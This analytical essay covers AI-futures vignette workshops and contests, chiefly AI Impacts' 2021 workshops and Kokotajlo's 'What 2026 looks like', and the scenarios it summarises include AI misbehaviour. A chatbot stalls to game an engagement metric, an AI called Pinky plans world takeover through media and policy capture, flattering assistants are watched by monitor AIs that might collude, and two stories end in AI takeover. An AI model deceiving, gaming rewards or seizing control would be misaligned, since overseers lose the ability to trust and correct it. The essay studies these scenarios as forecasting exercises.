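# Workshops and contests for writing AI futures

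## What a vignette workshop or worldbuilding contest is

At a vignette workshop, often held online, people write short accounts of how the future of artificial intelligence (AI) might go, read one another's drafts and point out whatever seems unlikely. In a worldbuilding contest, organisers publish rules, entrants describe a future world that fits them, and judges award prizes. Vignette workshops take their name from the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), run by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI may develop. The main contest is the *Worldbuilding competition*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, held in 2022 with up to $100,000 in prizes.

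The workshops' organizers thought experts were too vague about AI. An expert can predict that AI will arrive gradually, or that governments will step in, without naming the year or the government. A story forces the writer to supply such details. But the writer also follows instructions, answers critics and may want to please judges, so it is unclear how much of the finished story reflects the writer's view of AI and how much reflects the event.

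### Terms

A vignette is a short, concrete account of one way the future of AI could unfold, which its author shares for others to criticise and improve. A scenario is longer and usually moves through dated stages. A worldbuild describes a future world in several parts that must be consistent with each other. Entrants to the 2022 contest supplied a timeline, two short stories, answers to set questions and a piece of art, video or music. These categories overlap. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) was written as a vignette for the AI Impacts workshop, but it is also a scenario because it runs year by year from 2022 to 2026.

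Nearly all of these stories use a few terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as a person at every intellectual task. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and it can fail in mundane ways. In Kokotajlo's vignette, a company in 2024 trains a chatbot to hold users' attention, which it measures by the length of the conversation, and the chatbot learns to prolong conversations by stalling.

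Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more powerful AI. It is fast in *AI 2027* (2025), a long scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Nine months separate an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer from superintelligence, though its writers thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible. One commenter on the Future of Life Institute's launch post suggested calling a takeoff slow if the world economy takes eight years to double, growing about 9% a year, before it ever doubles in two. The choice of speed determines much of the plot, since nine months leaves little time for a treaty or an election.

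### Before AI

Organisations had people write about possible futures long before the subject was AI. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, worked out how a nuclear war might begin and proceed, since nobody had data on one. Pierre Wack's planners at the oil company Shell brought scenario planning into business around 1970. They gave managers several contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one with a supply crisis, before the 1973 embargo caused a real one. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the methods available for AI, from novels and expert surveys to video games and role-play, and describes the weaknesses of each. Novelists have to entertain, which pulls them towards extremes, and they are rarely held to account for misleading readers. Panels of experts risk groupthink and conservatism.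 Workshops that mix experts with the public need money, skilled facilitators and a lot of tutoring. When Avin drafted the chapter, before 2020, he knew of no participatory workshop on the long-term future of AI. The vignette workshops partly and cheaply filled that gap by combining storytelling with objections from colleagues.

### Three purposes

Some writers try to describe the future they think is most likely. Kokotajlo set himself this aim in 2021, and his test was that he knew of no similarly detailed history that seemed clearly more plausible to him. Four years later, he and his co-authors gave the goal of *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy". They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. One of the team suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat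 the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Others want to cover the range of possibilities. AI Impacts lists this among its project's purposes, as a way to reduce bias in thinking about the future. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios into three groups by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, which CFG chose for diversity as well as plausibility. Each scenario in such a set has to be possible and different from the others, but it doesn't have to be likely. A fair criticism of the set would be that it leaves out something important.

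The third purpose is to describe a future people would want. The Future of Life Institute told entrants that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and that their scenarios didn't have to be the most probable ones, as long as their worlds were believable and consistent. It reasoned that films and the press supply plenty of dystopias, and that people who want to steer a technology need some idea of where to steer it. It is therefore fairer to criticize an entry because its future is unreachable or undesirable than because it is unlikely.

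Readers can mistake a story written for one purpose for a story written for another. If a contest requires hopeful futures, a hundred hopeful entries do not make a good outcome more likely. One document can also serve two purposes. *AI 2027*, for example, has a second ending, written after the first from roughly the same starting point to show a more hopeful way things could go.

### Why a detailed story is not a forecast

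Suppose a story has twenty steps, each of them 90% likely, and suppose the steps are independent, so that one coming true makes no difference to the others. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That is about 12%, so a writer who is rightly confident about every step should still consider the whole story unlikely.

The steps in a story usually depend on each other, so the probability of the whole story is the product of each step's probability given everything before it. If early events make the later ones nearly certain, say 99% each, a story with 20 steps has a probability of about 82%. At 80% each, it is just over 1%. Kokotajlo's year-by-year method (write one year, take it as given, write the most plausible next year) keeps each step's probability as high as the writer can manage, but the product still shrinks as the story gets longer.

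If the same twenty steps make up a plan, the plan fails 88% of the time. But a particular story of failure, such as one in which only step seven goes wrong, has a probability of only 1.4%, a ninth of the probability that everything works. Someone looking for the single most plausible story will therefore write the one in which the plan succeeds, even though the plan is more likely to fail. This is a good reason to write several stories, and to be careful about what "most plausible" means when there is only one.

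Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, argued that each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers its probability but may make it seem more likely, because people judge a story by how well it matches their picture of how the world works. In July 1982 they tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, since every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, when the scenario included an invasion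 that could have caused it.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gave two examples of a realism critique, a comment that a step in a story would not happen that way or needs explaining. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The other asked the writer to say more about why and how twenty nations promise not to build a certain kind of AI. If the writer replaces an unlikely step with a likelier one, the story becomes more probable. If the writer adds a particular reason for the twenty nations' promise, the story reads better but becomes less probable, because the reason must also be true. AI Impacts has its writers revise until the realism critiques subside, which is a sign that the critics find the story convincing but not that it is likely.

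People are less likely to rate a combination of events as more common than one of its parts if they first estimate the parts separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the researchers first asked for the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Workshop critics could similarly estimate the probability of each step in a scenario before judging the whole.

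### What a story can still teach

The exercise can still be useful. In the twenty-step example, the expected number of correct steps is eighteen, and the chance that at least eighteen come true is about two in three. A reader who checks the story years later will probably find it wrong as a whole but right in most of its parts, and those parts may be what a planner needs. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on probabilities. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

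A story is also a decent test of an abstract view. Someone who believes that AI will cause human extinction, or that a certain safety plan will work, should be able to write down one sequence of events in which it happens. AI Impacts puts this check first among its purposes. Kokotajlo quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write out world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion because he could not produce a consistent, plausible version himself, except for a "ridiculously fast" takeoff. Kokotajlo had similar trouble in his own attempt, where at numerous points he judged that what he had written seemed implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on. Such difficulties tell people something useful about their own views that is hard to discover in abstract discussion.

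### Four choices, and how to tell whether they mattered

The organisers of a vignette workshop or worldbuilding contest decide what to ask for, how people should write, who criticises the drafts, and which stories the public sees.

The brief is everything the organisers tell writers about what to produce, including its purpose, format and assumptions. A contest brief may contain ground rules, which are facts about the imagined world that every entrant must accept. In the Future of Life Institute's contest, the year was 2045 and AGI had existed for at least five years. Stories written to different briefs may differ because of the briefs or because of who chose to write them, since someone who enters a contest for hopeful futures may have been hopeful already. Assigning briefs at random would separate these effects. Without random assignment, it helps to look at what the rules did not settle.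 The contest rules excluded major wars, so peace in the entries isn't evidence that entrants expected it. The rules left open whether one AI system would dominate or many would compete, so it is worth counting how many entrants described each.

It is harder to tell from outside how a story was written. Kokotajlo objects that "most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author already has in mind, and his year-by-year method is meant to prevent this. *AI 2027* was written the same way, period by period until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten by the same method. A contest brief can rule this method out. If it requires that 2045 turn out well, entrants know the ending before they start and can only reason back from it. Measuring the effect of writing order would ideally require forward and backward versions of a story by the same author, or failing that, an honest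 account of the order in which the author came up with its parts.

Comparing drafts from before and after the comments, alongside the comments themselves, can show how criticism changed a story, but published stories rarely preserve all three. *What 2026 looks like* includes one visible correction. Kokotajlo had written that most of America gets its news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, and an inserted note credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with pointing out that this is probably an exaggeration, since many older Americans rely on television, radio and print. He left the original sentence in place. Here criticism corrected a fact without changing the plot, but one note can't show what the comments did elsewhere.

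Measuring the effect of selection requires comparing the winners with all the entries. The Future of Life Institute reported 144 teams and 20 finalists in its contest. If some kind of future is common among the finalists and rare among the rest, the judges' choices explain the difference. The comparison will understate their influence, because entrants who have read the judging criteria adjust their entries before submitting them. Workshops also select, even without prizes. The vignettes that AI Impacts displays are a subset of those its project and similar efforts produced, and the group says it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios to write.

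On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about its contest, one entrant said that AGI would probably progress much more slowly than it does in their own story. They called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and still be handled carefully enough for people to have a real chance of survival. Comparing the finished texts could not have revealed this gap between what the writer believed and what they submitted. Writers can only report the constraints they noticed, though. An entrant who already expected AGI by 2040 and a peaceful world after it would have felt no constraint to report.

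## The AI Impacts vignette workshops of 2021

AI Impacts, run by Katja Grace, broke large questions about AI into ones small enough to research. To judge whether AI might improve in a sudden jump, for example, the group looked for jumps in older technologies, which led it to ask how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney built his. But Grace doubted that better answers to the large questions would help people much. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan 2021), a podcast interview released a month after the June workshop, she said that learning AI is twice as likely to arrive soon as people had thought gives them about "one bit of information" on what to do. She thought it might be more useful to work out the details of the scenarios, since people who worried about AI were picturing quite different things. Some imagined a single system that takes everything at once, while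 others imagined AI corporations that compete one another into oblivion. She added that this was her view at that moment, not one she had long considered.

Grace also had evidence that direct questions to experts give unstable answers. She was first author of a survey of researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, but a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations only within about 120 years, although Grace thought the two questions should be basically equivalent. Asking for the year in which a probability is reached, instead of the probability by a given year, also made the predicted dates about a decade earlier. The wording of a request for a story presumably affects the answer too.

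John Salvatier, one of Grace's co-authors on the survey, gave her and Daniel Kokotajlo the idea for the workshops. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo worked, supported the project. It is a research group that aims to prevent large-scale suffering in the future. Grace and Kokotajlo held a trial "Vignettes Day" some months before June 2021. Kokotajlo reported only that it was small and that they found it fun and interesting.

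On 15 June he invited the public to a larger event on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 June, from ten in the morning until about four in the afternoon, California time. It was held in the Walled Garden, an online meeting space belonging to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. He suggested that people come on Friday if this counted as work, on Saturday if it counted as play, and on both days if they were keen. The two days totalled about twelve hours, including introductions and chatting.

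### Draft, criticise, amend

Participants were to write a history of the future that focused on whatever mattered for AI, critique each other's drafts, revise their own, and repeat the process. They could then add the finished vignette to AI Impacts' collection. Kokotajlo said he wanted the exercise to help people understand their own views better.

His two sample critiques call for different fixes. One, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", applies when a draft leaves out an actor. For example, a company in the draft might build a system that can break into any computer network and, in the next paragraph, be selling it worldwide. The writer can add the government's reaction or explain why there was none, perhaps because officials learned of the system too late. Either change affects what follows. If the government takes over the company, the writer has to cut the worldwide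 sales and whatever depended on them.

The other critique is a request to explain why twenty nations would promise not to build agent AI (AI that pursues goals by acting on its own), not a claim that the promise is impossible. The writer has to decide who proposed the treaty, how one country would find out that another was cheating, and what the countries outside it were doing. A writer who can't answer these questions has found a gap in their account of the treaty, and possibly in their own reasons for believing in treaties.

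Both critiques resemble an objection that Grace makes to abstract arguments about AI. She told Filan that people often find a true model and then fail to notice everything else going on in the world. For instance, more competent agents do tend to gain more resources, but other people also decide whom to trust with a position, watch those they distrust, and often change the rules when someone finds a loophole. She concluded that these obstacles raise quantitative questions about how clever an AI would have to be to get round them and how long machines would take to become that clever. A story makes such omissions easier to see because it has to show what the other people are doing.

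Kokotajlo's plan had no rule for when to stop. That October, AI Impacts added one, which was to revise until the realism critiques subside. But critiques can subside because the writer has fixed the problems, because the critics have grown tired of the story, or because they share a questionable assumption with the writer. AI Impacts didn't specify how many critics a draft needed or ask that someone new read the revised version, which would be an easy way to distinguish these cases. A two-day event may well end before the critiques subside.

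### What the organisers left to the writers

Kokotajlo told people that they didn't need literary skill or creativity. They didn't need realistic views about the future either, since the idea was to write down the views they had and improve them. They could also come just to criticise, which has an advantage because someone with no story of their own has no rival version of the future to defend.

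Kokotajlo also didn't set a date for AGI or a length or ending for the stories. Writers could have AI kill everyone or make everyone rich, provided the others found the steps plausible. If the stories lean towards disaster or a certain kind of company, the written instructions are therefore a poor explanation, and the mix of participants is a better one. He advertised on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum (for people who try to do good by evidence and argument) and AI Impacts' blog, and one early volunteer promised to bring others along. Participants who had read similar things and had similar worries could have written similar stories whatever the instructions.

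Kokotajlo linked to a "random future generator" for people who didn't know how to begin. A random starting point can counteract a writer's habits, because the writer has to make sense of a world they did not choose. But he offered the generator only as something people might be interested in, and he left it out of his version of the announcement for the AI Impacts blog.

### Five purposes and no sampling method

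AI Impacts gave five purposes for the project: checking abstract views, covering the range of plausible scenarios, developing better intuitions, noticing themes that recur across stories, and keeping a collection that others could use. The project had no systematic method for choosing scenarios, which matters more for some of these purposes than for others.

It does little harm to the check on abstract views, because a view passes if a single story survives criticism, however the writer chose that story. Failure is harder to interpret, because a better-informed writer might have succeeded.

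Suppose a company builds the first AGI in eight vignettes out of ten, and a government does so in the other two. This count would mostly reflect the expectations of the small group that chose which stories were worth writing, because the vignettes are not a fair sample of plausible futures. Recurring themes can also skew intuitions. Someone who works through ten stories about companies will find it easier to imagine an eleventh, and may mistake that ease for likelihood.

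To fill out the space of scenarios, the organisers needed a list of what the space contains, though not a random sample. They could have chosen a few important facts, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, who builds the first AGI and whether others can copy it, and asked for a story about every combination. Without such assignments, nobody could tell whether a future was missing because it was implausible or because nobody had felt like writing it. But four facts with two values each already give sixteen combinations, and AI Impacts had run two small workshops by October 2021. It still listed only two on the version of its page last edited in November 2022.

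### The vignettes

The most widely read vignette from the workshop was Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, which scored 596 points on LessWrong. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote two others, which scored 155 and 45. Both link to Kokotajlo's announcement, and Wentworth described them as fictional snippets from the "AI Vignettes Day".

*The Language of Bird*, posted on 27 June 2021, the day after the workshop, is the transcript of an imaginary talk at a 2028 conference for Python programmers. The speaker introduces Bird, a programming language built on the discovery that the brain stores its higher-level concepts in mathematical structures. A programmer who imports "Bookshelf" from Bird gets an accurate translation of the human concept of a bookshelf. Programmers can also write "put a strawberry on a plate" as a training objective, and the AI will learn to do that without exploiting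 a loophole. But Bird leaves out everything people take for granted, such as not killing anyone in the process. People in 2028 therefore use it mainly for smart contracts (agreements written as computer code), where law and custom supply the rest. An objective like "do what I mean" is not yet possible because nobody understands the right structures for agency and self-reference.

Wentworth wrote that he didn't think this future was likely. It was roughly what he would expect if his own research went far better than he really expected, people adopted it quickly, and most other AI research stalled in the meantime. The comments are long and technical, and mostly discuss whether the alignment idea would work. One reader pointed out that a computer could learn "Alice is following human norms" by watching, but that "I am following human norms" is harder to teach, because people can only label what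 they can observe and the system may be deceiving them. Nobody questioned the vignette's realism by asking how one team's language spread so fast or why the rest of the field stood still, though Wentworth had already conceded both points in his introduction.

In *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World*, posted on 6 July, an AI called Pinky explains to its user, Brian, why world domination will take at least fifteen years. Pinky can soon earn a few trillion dollars by replacing call centres, advertising, most of the media and the entire software industry. It expects to need five years to dominate the media and another five to control most government policy in practice. After that, it faces tasks that intelligence alone can't speed up much. Pinky can run the physical experiments needed for nuclear fusion less than ten times faster than people can, and it expects the design alone to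 take at least two years. It also can't manage an empire through copies of itself, because the copies would have to learn different things to specialise, and then they would stop understanding one another. For at least ten years, it will be cheaper to have humans build things than to kill them and use robots.

Here readers did question whether the steps were plausible. One thought Pinky should be able to solve the coordination problem. Another thought a good AGI might make 2% a day on the stock market, which would multiply its money about 140 times in a year of 250 trading days. Wentworth largely agreed. He didn't expect coordination between the copies to be a serious obstacle either, and he thought an AI could probably earn such returns on a small account, but he said the story was "conditioning on the world where such things are hard".

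This reply shows a gap in the critique loop. Some facts in a story are background variables, which the writer can set but the characters can't change, and Wentworth had set the difficulty of coordination on purpose. A critic who objects to that setting is asking for a different story. A useful critic would accept it and ask whether the rest follows, for example whether a government facing an AI with only a modest advantage would really let it take over the media for five years. Under AI Impacts' stopping rule, both kinds of comment count as realism critiques, and a writer who amended the story to satisfy every one of them would no longer be exploring the question they started with.

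Donald Hobson, another LessWrong user, posted a three-paragraph vignette directly under the announcement. In it, an AI system learns to produce persuasive ideologies on demand, and research institutes fill with ideologues. Neighbours fight small civil wars, chips get worse, and the people who could generate new ideologies lose the technology because they never shared it widely. Many years of stagnation follow. The vignette has no dates or named countries. It would have been a good candidate for Kokotajlo's question about the US government, but nobody in the thread replied to it.

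Grace wrote her own vignette in 2021, which appeared later with her permission. In it, a hand-sized disk called Pepi accompanies people everywhere from 2025 and makes suggestions. It has learned from recorded conversations to say what people are glad to hear. People come to suspect that Pepi has its own aims, so they set thousands of separately trained systems, the Peeperi, to watch it and each other. They reward the Peeperi for reporting any departure from what is best for humans, if other Peeperi report it independently. Everyone assumes that the Peeperi are also malign, but that their aims differ and that whoever exposed an attempt at a secret agreement would earn a reward.

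The story is a concrete version of a safety proposal, which is what AI Impacts had asked for. Its weakest step is the claim that the watchers know at least as much about the mind they watch as it knows about itself. The arrangement depends on that knowledge, and Grace doesn't explain how people achieved it.

### One story and fourteen comments

The best surviving record of the critique loop comes from a story written outside the workshop. By late September 2021 Edouard Harris had posted *AI takeoff story* (Harris, 2021), set in a world where simple AI models keep getting smarter as companies make them bigger. Kokotajlo said it was exactly what he had hoped to inspire and sent Harris fourteen questions and objections, all of which Harris answered.

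Harris agreed to make changes in response to four of the comments. He had written that after AI took over simple programming, writing and video work, unemployment rose to levels last seen at the start of the Covid crisis. Kokotajlo estimated that the United States had between half a million and a million such jobs, out of more than a hundred million, so losing them all would add less than one percentage point to unemployment. Harris said he would delete the sentence. He raised the computing cost of his most advanced model from nearly $1 billion to over $10 billion. He agreed that a passage on military drones did not advance the plot, and that a scheme in which the AI redesigned itself fit poorly with his premise that simple designs win. He then noted on the post that he had made several changes.

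Three of the four changes were cuts and the other was a corrected number, whereas in the twenty-nations example the critic's question leads the writer to add detail. Harris also refused some requests. Kokotajlo wanted dates so that readers could judge whether events moved too fast, but Harris replied that he had chosen to describe a chain of events and didn't know enough to hold strong views on timing.

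The comment that mattered most for the plot came from Kokotajlo. In the story, the world ends after a careful company trains its model with expensive precautions, and he asked what had gone wrong and why the precautions had failed. Harris answered that he had deliberately left this vague because publishing his real view of the danger might be slightly risky. As a result, he said, the story strongly implied an ending he didn't believe was very likely. Another reader complained that the AI went from ordinary business to remaking reality with no step in between, and that this was the third story they had seen with this jump. Harris agreed with that criticism too.

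So criticism improved the claims that readers could check with a search and some arithmetic, but it left the most consequential and least explained step unchanged. By AI Impacts' rule the story was unfinished, because a serious critique of its realism remained unresolved. Harris had a reason for leaving it that way that more comments could not have changed. The ending was not his forecast, but readers could learn this only from the comments.

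### The collection

AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) combines vignettes from the project, mostly drafts open to comment, with other works written to understand the future of AI and with mainstream entertainment. AI Impacts published the collection on 12 April 2021, before the June workshop, and updated it in October, on the day it described the project. It generally included works that it judged to contain enough that was plausible or "correctly evocative" to be worth considering. It considered entertainment that was prominent or that people recommended when it asked on social media.

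Readers can sort the entries by tags, which are hidden by default. One group of tags gives the type of work, such as vignette or film. Another gives themes, such as "failure modes" or "largeness of mindspace", meaning the great variety of possible minds. A third gives kinds of scenario, such as "fast takeoff", "government project" and "brain emulations", which are working computer copies of human brains. The tags could in principle show which futures nobody had written about, but many entries were only partly filled in, and AI Impacts marked these "unfinished" so that readers could filter them out.

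Each entry could also carry a rating for how strongly AI Impacts recommended it to people who want to think about the future of AI. The rating combined realism, a tendency to evoke useful intuitions, and ease of reading. AI Impacts called it very rough and probably inconsistent. Even if the rating were applied perfectly, a dull story in which every step is plausible and a gripping one with a silly plot could receive the same rating, so readers can't use it to find the stories that held up best under criticism. Writers had been told that their vignettes needed no literary merit, but a well-written one still had a better chance of a strong recommendation.

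### What nobody counted

AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published an attendance figure for either workshop, though it called both small. The closest evidence is a few replies to Kokotajlo on the Effective Altruism Forum. One person put their chance of joining on Friday at 75%, and another put theirs for Saturday at 60% and later cut it to 30%. There is also no count of the drafts that people began, finished or abandoned, and no list of who criticised which. The vignettes that can still be tied to the event are those whose writers mentioned it or linked to it, and these may well be the ones their writers liked best.

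A commenter on the Forum wondered whether the organisers should poll participants afterwards for questions to put on forecasting platforms, where people assign probabilities to future events and later see how they did. That would have given the group dated predictions to check, and it might also have shown which steps in the stories their writers believed.

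## The workshop vignette "What 2026 Looks Like" and its record

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* can be checked, unlike most vignettes from the workshops, whose writers gave no dates or didn't believe in the future they described. He posted it on 6 August 2021, six weeks after the June workshop and more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected the world to diverge from it quickly, and he asked anyone who later criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

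### One thread, year by year

The thread about chatbots shows how, in Kokotajlo's year-by-year method, each year limits the next.

In Kokotajlo's version of 2022, companies tune large models to hold conversations. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them anyway. Programmers start to dream of assistants that can carry out a request like "Buy me a USB stick" by searching, comparing prices and paying. They hope to build these from "bureaucracies", his word for several uses of a model arranged like an office, where one part takes the request and passes the shopping to another.

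In the vignette, everyone in 2023 says assistants are just around the corner. Investors pour money into start-ups, but most of the start-ups' apps don't work, and many of the promises go unmet in 2024. Companies let models write notes to themselves to work through a task in stages, but the models go off track and drift into gibberish. Growth slows because most people who enjoy chatting with a machine already do, and the excitement fades.

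In Kokotajlo's vignette, the models can talk by the end of 2024 but can't stick to a task. That changes in 2025 through work on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Researchers build a language model into a larger system and have it play against large numbers of people, training the whole system by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that succeeds. In 2026 companies use the same technique to make assistants that can do serious work. These merge with the entertainment chatbots, because users like a companion that can also do tasks such as ordering toothpaste, and hundreds of millions of people talk to one regularly.

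A writer who started from "assistants in 2026" and worked backwards could easily have left out the disappointing year. Kokotajlo, working forwards, had to decide what people would do with products that almost worked. For the falling cost of computing, though, he adjusted existing forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when very powerful AI would become affordable. He later called such trends the skeleton of the story.

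### A question he reached by writing

In the 2026 of Kokotajlo's vignette, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and some ask them what they feel and want, millions of times a day. Companies in the story were already training chatbots in 2024 to give acceptable answers about politics, so Kokotajlo had to consider what they would train chatbots to say about themselves. He told the magazine Asterisk that he thought of this question only when he got to this part of the story (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

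In Kokotajlo's story, chatbots learn how they were made because ignorant answers disappoint users. Contradictory answers embarrass the company, so training pushes each chatbot towards one consistent account of itself. Users find a chatbot that denies having feelings boring, and they get round the denial by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. Chatbots therefore end up describing what hurts and pleases them, complaining that the system is rigged, and saying they hope for a world where humans and AIs live in harmony. Kokotajlo called this "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term. The companies settle for making chatbots warn users that the subject is speculative before discussing it. Nobody can convince anyone else that they know whether the chatbots mean what they say.

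Writing the vignette led Kokotajlo to a good question years early, but he has changed his mind about this passage more than once. In October 2023 he wrote that he could have worked out at the time that a handful of large companies would control the best models and face too little competition to give users the chatbots they wanted, so the "sanitized" version would win. In 2026 he told Collier that the passage was partly right and partly wrong, since the companies had begun with flat denials of feeling, as he predicted, but had then tried other approaches. Collier objected that Anthropic and xAI had designed their chatbots' characters out of conviction, not to please the market, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

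### What readers challenged

One reader of the original post argued that AI in the story was so important and prominent that any functional government would be regulating it or threatening to. The workshop announcement had used nearly the same objection as its sample critique. Kokotajlo had explained in the story that AI propaganda has polarised the West so badly that its politicians can't act. If that propaganda doesn't arrive, the reader's objection is unanswered.

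Another reader in the discussion thread doubted that the internet could split into separate political territories so quickly. In the story, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo conceded that a complete right-wing set of services by about 2024 was probably too bold and that he should think about it more. The rapid split turned out to be one of the story's worst mistakes, but the criticism changed nothing in the vignette, and its 2026 section still includes the Christian Coalition.

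One critic pointed out that the largest models in Kokotajlo's story were, in 2023, only about three times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and doubted that this would make much difference. But the excitement the story predicted did come, starting with ChatGPT, which ran on an improved descendant of GPT-3. Toning down the excitement to satisfy the critic would have made the story less accurate.

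### Why the story stops in 2026

When he posted the vignette, Kokotajlo said he wanted feedback on the first five years before writing 2027, and would continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or something similar. He never published the rest. After ChatGPT came out, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about. When he introduced *AI 2027* in 2025, he said he had "chickened out". OpenAI had also hired him about a year after the vignette appeared, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the job limited how far he could speculate in public.

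Stopping there changed how people read the story. Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had agreed with it without noticing where it was heading. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need for a takeover, or for speeding up AI research, that the AIs in his 2026 lacked even in weak form. One reader replied that AGI would come in the mid-2030s, but mostly disputed Kokotajlo's idea that swarms of solar collectors might surround the Sun by about 2029. They and several others then argued at length about thermodynamics. Kokotajlo had asked for disagreements about the years up to 2026 and got very few.

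The takeover in the draft comes in 2027, although Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was then around 2029. Writing a story year by year may make it run fast. The most likely version of any single year has no serious delay, such as a war or a technique that fails, so a story built from the most likely version of each year has none either.

A commenter suggested another bias. If two copies of the same person wrote the story, one in yearly steps and the other in two-year steps, they might describe nearly the same events, with the second spreading them over twice as many years. The commenter didn't expect a full doubling, but would have been surprised to see no effect. Randomly assigning writers to one interval or the other could test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

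### The forecasts against events

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (February 2025) picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 7 wrong and 9 in between (the totals in his table are off by one in two places). The share he marked fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. He spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, though some items, like "the hype is building", are hard to score any other way. He found that the technical claims did better than the social ones and that the story was, if anything, too cautious about AI's abilities.

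The table covers the main forecasts, including some for 2025 and 2026 that came after his scoring.

| Forecast, with its year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue recoups it within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Hit |
| US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Wrong date |
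| Largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ operations (2024) | Estimates for 2024 were close to this | Hit |
| Companies train nothing substantially bigger (2024) | They trained some bigger models but also turned to efficiency | Disputed |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Factories came late and the shortage got worse | Miss |
| Harris wins the presidency (2024) | Trump won | Miss |
| AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits into political territories (2024–26) | Far less propaganda than forecast, and no such split | Miss |
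| Progress comes from running models for longer (2025) | Models that reason at length appeared in late 2024 | Hit |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts (2025) | Meta's Cicero did well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Wrong date |
| Training on games like Diplomacy produces useful agents (2025–26) | Training on coding, mathematics and web research did | Miss |
| Assistants do serious work (2026) | They do | Hit |
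| Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots regularly (2026) | More than a billion people use AI | Hit, but too low |

The verdicts depend partly on who gives them and what evidence they use. Collier counted the forecast that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the things that didn't happen, while Spicer listed it among the story's three most impressive predictions. Spicer first compared Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run with a model trained on 3.5×10²⁴ operations, which would make the figure fourteen times too high. A commenter pointed him to Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 3×10²⁵, and he corrected his source.

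Although the vignette was right about revenue, two billion dollars a year doesn't make a company profitable. It covers a training run of a few hundred million, but the company also has to pay to run its models and train the next ones.

Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. Spicer found that seven new ones had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. The story's prediction of a new shortage in 2026 looks right only if one ignores its prediction that the earlier shortage would end first. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were just one case and that he had also written that there would be no self-driving cars. He wrote that in 2023 they "don't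 seem to be happening anytime soon". That was a fair description of the mood at the time, but Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. He underestimated progress on cars, so the record doesn't show that he generally underestimates how long physical work takes.

He also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In his story, by 2025 better methods have cut the computing needed to train a large model to a tenth of its 2020 level. That was faster than Cotra had forecast, but a comment quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a report card on his later scenario, put the real rate at 200% a year, compared with the 30% she had assumed. At 200% a year, efficiency triples annually and improves 243-fold in five years, not tenfold. An error of this size may explain why Spicer found the story too cautious about capabilities.

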